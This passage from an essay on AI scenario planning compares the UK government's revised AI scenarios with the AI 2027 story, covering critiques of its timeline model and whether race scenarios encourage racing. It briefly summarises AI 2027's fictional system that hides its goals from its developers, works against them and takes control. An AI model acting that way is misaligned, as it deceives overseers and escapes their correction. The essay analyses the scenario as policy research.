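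The approach has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to judge how strongly an answer about 2027 favours a particular future in 2030, and nobody can score that judgement until then. Second, the tournament tested training for forecasters, so it supports the combined method only indirectly. Sarma and colleagues favour the combination but warn that planning informed by forecasts rarely develops through ad hoc processes, and that senior officials will probably have to direct it.

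### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, is also extremely detailed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as successive generations of AI do more and more of the company's research, while China steals one of the models and tries to catch up.

The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, rather than first choosing factors and checking combinations of them. They threw out early versions and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. In late 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain finds signs that its leading system is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In the first, the company races on, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the second, a more hopeful ending that the team added later,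 the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can check their reasoning.

The two endings are useful for studying a single decision, because everything before it is the same, but they are poorly suited to testing a budget. In both, AI progress is extremely fast, one American company leads and China is close behind, so an official could not use them to test a plan against a future in which progress stalled or several countries had equally good systems.

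The title increased the risk that readers would treat the story as a forecast. The authors thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for the central developments, but their median dates were generally later. Even the most likely year can have a probability below 50%.

One clear benefit of the detail was that people could check it. The AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of the story takes about 18 months. It later revised the 65% figure upwards. By November 2026 the group's own forecast was again close to the story's dates.

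That is a respectable record for a scenario that many readers considered absurd. But the authors graded their own work, and the grades cover only about the first nine months after publication, when the story mostly extended existing trends. The grades provide little evidence about the frightening parts of *AI 2027*, such as a system that hides its goals from its developers and then takes control. The November forecast is the same group's opinion, so it is not independent confirmation of the story.

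Probably the strongest outside criticism came from a physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). It concerned the calculations behind the dates. One version of the model assumed that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete takes 10% less time than the previous doubling. If the first takes *d* months, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

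d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

so AI reaches tasks of unlimited length within a fixed time, wherever it starts. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and the target is a task of 160 hours. Starting from 15-minute tasks, AI gets there in about 31 months. Starting from one-minute tasks, it needs only about six months more. With a constant doubling time, the worse start would cost it almost 20 months. Evidence about what AI can do today therefore has surprisingly little effect on the date, and the assumed shape of the curve does most of the work.

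The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticisms and revised its model. Later evidence has supported its conclusion more than its argument. The length of tasks AI can complete has recently been doubling faster than before, but this does not show that each future doubling will be faster than the last by the same proportion.

### What the British team changed

The British scenarios are harder to grade because they cover several futures and give none of them a probability. Their revision still shows which assumptions became outdated. By the time the team updated its 2023 scenarios, the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown about 180-fold in two years, according to figures cited by the Government Office for Science. ChatGPT's weekly users had quadrupled to around 800 million in little more than a year, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had ended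 America's uncontested lead.

The team kept the original factors almost unchanged because it decided that they still captured the main uncertainties, but it revised the states at the lower end. Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints, a future in the first set, and reflects the office's view that AI is now unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies could find new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed.

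Some of the other changes corrected mistakes in the first set rather than responding to new events. In that set, AI Disrupts the Workforce combined mass job losses with a score of only 3 out of 5 for AI use. The office raised the score to 5 in 2026 because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. The same reasoning applied in 2023, and a stricter consistency check could have caught the mistake. A department that used the first set to plan for unemployment might have underestimated how visible the warning signs would be, since heavy use of AI should appear in business surveys before mass unemployment begins.

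The new set will be easier to check. The office compares the spread of AI in Slow Burn to that of electricity in the early 20th century, in Open Frontier to the internet in the early 21st, and in Augmented Growth to smartphones in the 2010s. Statisticians can measure which comparison is closest. A wide set of futures will nearly always contain something like what happens, so including the right future is weak evidence that the planning worked. It would be better evidence if departments had made plans that held up.

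### Whether scenarios changed a decision

Companies outside AI have provided some specific examples of scenarios influencing decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario of a deregulated, globalised market convinced managers at UPS to invest in retail locations in 2001. The article calls such examples anecdotal, but it identifies a decision and the scenario behind it, which most claims that scenario planning is useful do not.

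There is less evidence on scenario planning for AI. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used its first set of AI scenarios to test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand, but neither the foreword nor the summary of the new edition names a policy that changed. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six things the office recommends that departments do with the new set, including asking what would become easier or harder in each future. These recommendations are not evidence of how officials have used the scenarios.

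The Department of Health and Social Care's documented adaptation of the scenarios, mentioned earlier, shows that officials thought them worth working with. Showing that the scenarios changed a decision would also require knowing what the department would have done without them.

In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. This is good evidence that the scenario drew attention, but Vance did not attribute any policy to it.

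The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research and concluded that scenarios fail to influence policy when they contain irrelevant information, lack support from the right people, have no firm place in the organisation or ignore the institutions around them. Testing whether a scenario is plausible or consistent would not reveal any of these problems, so even a well-made scenario can have no effect.

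Departments could collect better evidence with little effort by copying the first step of the transport workshops. Before reading any scenarios, officials would write down which option they preferred and how confident they were. Afterwards they would record what had changed and why, and a year later someone would check whether the department had acted on the change. This would not prove that the new decision was better, but it would at least show whether the workshop had changed policy, rather than only whether participants had enjoyed it.

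### Whether race scenarios encourage racing

A scenario that influences decisions may help bring about the future it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace. The American semiconductor industry used the trend as the baseline for its shared plans.

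A story about an AI race could work similarly. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is racing to build transformative AI, and would start racing itself if it put the chance above 30%. If a vivid scenario raises its estimate to 40%, it begins to race. Its rival notices and now has a real reason to race too. A government with a threshold of 50% would not start racing after the same scenario, so the danger is greatest when officials are already close to a decision.

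The transport workshops suggest that this can happen in practice. Experts who studied one scenario tended to shift towards investments that suited it, and an official who reads only a race scenario may similarly come to favour measures that suit a race. Vance's interview also suggests this. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

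*AI 2027* can support that conclusion even though it was written as a warning. Racing leads to disaster in the first ending, but in the hopeful ending OpenBrain can slow down partly because the United States is ahead. A reader could reasonably conclude that the first step is securing a bigger lead.

On the other hand, the race was under way long before the story appeared. The largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and the American government turned towards faster growth and less regulation in January 2025, three months before publication. Vance's worry about China did not depend on a scenario either. In the role-play games, players who knew the dangers well also raced, which suggests that competition alone can cause a race.

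Fear can encourage agreement as well as rivalry. The Government Office for Science says highly capable AI could drive an arms race but could also mobilise cooperation, and that insecure systems might do the same. None of this evidence measures the effect of publishing a scenario. A researcher could measure that effect fairly easily by giving officials a race story, a story about a successful agreement, or both, then asking how they would divide a budget between faster development and inspections.

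Until someone runs that experiment, it seems sensible to publish race scenarios alongside equally detailed accounts of how rivals might stop racing. Augmented Growth is not quite such an account, because its shared standards are mainly those of Western allies. Officials who want to consider a deal between the United States and China could use the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy story instead.
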